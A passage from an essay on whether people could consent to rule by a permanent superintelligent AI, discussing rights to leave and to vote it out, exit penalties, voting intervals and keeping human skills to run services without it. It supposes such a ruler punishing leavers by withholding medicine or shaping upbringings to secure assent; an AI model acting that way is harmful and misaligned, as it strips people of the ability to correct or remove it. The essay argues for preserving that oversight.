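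| An upbringing not designed to secure a yes | Lessons from the ruler's critics as well as its supporters | Too late to matter, but nobody should train him out of objecting | Carers who do not teach her to stop resisting |
| Somewhere to go | A community with jobs, schools and people she knows | Human carers in his present home | Human carers, or another home nearby |
| No penalty | She keeps her property, medicine and contact with her family | He keeps his treatment and his AI companion | Her care does not depend on what her brother says |
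| A ruler unable to block it | Courts and officials who can enforce her choice | A court that his daughter can reach | An outside body that can act without the ruler's permission |

A penalty for leaving can be hard to distinguish from an ordinary loss. If a young woman moves to a community that rejects the ruler, the hospitals there may be worse, and the ruler does not have to build her a new one. But the ruler could share the formula for a medicine with almost no effort. If it withheld the formula from people who left, it would be punishing them.

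Moving may harm both adults. People with advanced dementia often become frightened and confused when they move, and the woman depends on a few people she trusts. An alternative would have to come to them, such as a human nurse in the same building. Somebody would need to keep training such nurses even if machine care were cheaper and most families preferred it.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. A court order against the ruler is useful only if people can carry it out, and after fifty years there might be nobody left who knew how to run a power grid without the ruler. Hospitals test their backup generators to make sure they will start. Human officials could likewise run each essential service for a few weeks every year. This would be inconvenient and sometimes expensive, but it would show whether people still had the skills to govern themselves.

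### Leaving and ending the rule

Disaffirmance releases only the person who cancels the contract. When the Melendez sisters cancelled theirs, their mother was still bound, and the school's terms for other pupils did not change. Similarly, a girl who rejected the superintelligence at eighteen would leave it in power over everyone else, and she should not be able to end its rule over eight billion people by herself.

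But a personal right to leave, which Locke thought every child had, would give her only limited protection from a world ruler. She could move to a self-governing community and still depend on the ruler's decisions about war, climate and disease. Her departure would also put little pressure on a ruler with eight billion subjects. She would also need a share in a collective power to dismiss the ruler.

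She would need both the right to vote and the right to leave. If she could only vote, a contented majority could keep her under the ruler all her life. But if the only right were to leave, people who cannot easily do so would have no protection once the others had gone. This matters most to the man and the woman, who are unlikely to leave and so depend on others being willing and able to change the government where they live. A separate community of healthy young dissenters would not help them, and it might draw away some of the people most likely to speak up about their care.

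### Whether exit would destroy stability

Supporters of permanence will object that letting people remove the ruler or leave would ruin what makes the arrangement valuable, which is that a permanent ruler can plan for centuries. If every generation can remove the ruler, factions may begin preparing for the succession, and the ruler may neglect unpopular but necessary work to win the next vote. If individuals can leave, rich and healthy people might do so when their taxes rise, and fewer people would be left to pay for the care of those who remain.

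Frequent votes make it more likely that people will dismiss a good ruler by mistake. Suppose that each vote carries a 2% chance of this. Over seventy years, the chance of at least one such mistake would be 1 − 0.98⁷⁰, or about 76%, with annual votes and 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 13%, with a vote every ten years. However, with ten-year intervals, a ruler that turned bad at a random time would govern for five years on average before the next vote, compared with six months under annual votes. A sensible design might use ten-year intervals and let a large petition trigger an early vote.

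People can also make exit slow without making it impossible. A country that wants to leave the European Union gives notice and normally has two years to negotiate its departure. The United Kingdom gave notice in 2017 and left in 2020, after a bitter dispute, and the Union survived. Similar rules could stop a frightened electorate from dismissing a superintelligence in a week. Some obligations could continue after an exit, such as a ban on engineered plagues, if independent inspectors enforced it. People who left could also keep contributing for a few years to the care of dependents who stayed.

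Being able to leave an arrangement may improve it even for those who stay. In the 1970s, many American states began to let one spouse end a marriage without the other's agreement. The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found that domestic violence and suicide among women fell in the states that did so. One plausible explanation is that some husbands behaved better once their wives could leave. A superintelligence might not respond to that pressure, and a benevolent one would not need it. But a proxy who cannot tell whether the superintelligence is benevolent has good reason to want the dependent to be able to leave.

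Making the ruler permanent would still have an advantage if the power to dismiss it caused wars, and no voting schedule can rule that out. But if people dismissed a good ruler and life became much worse, they could normally reappoint it, as long as they had kept it running as an adviser. Children who had suffered in the meantime would have a real grievance, though they would also be able to vote for its return.
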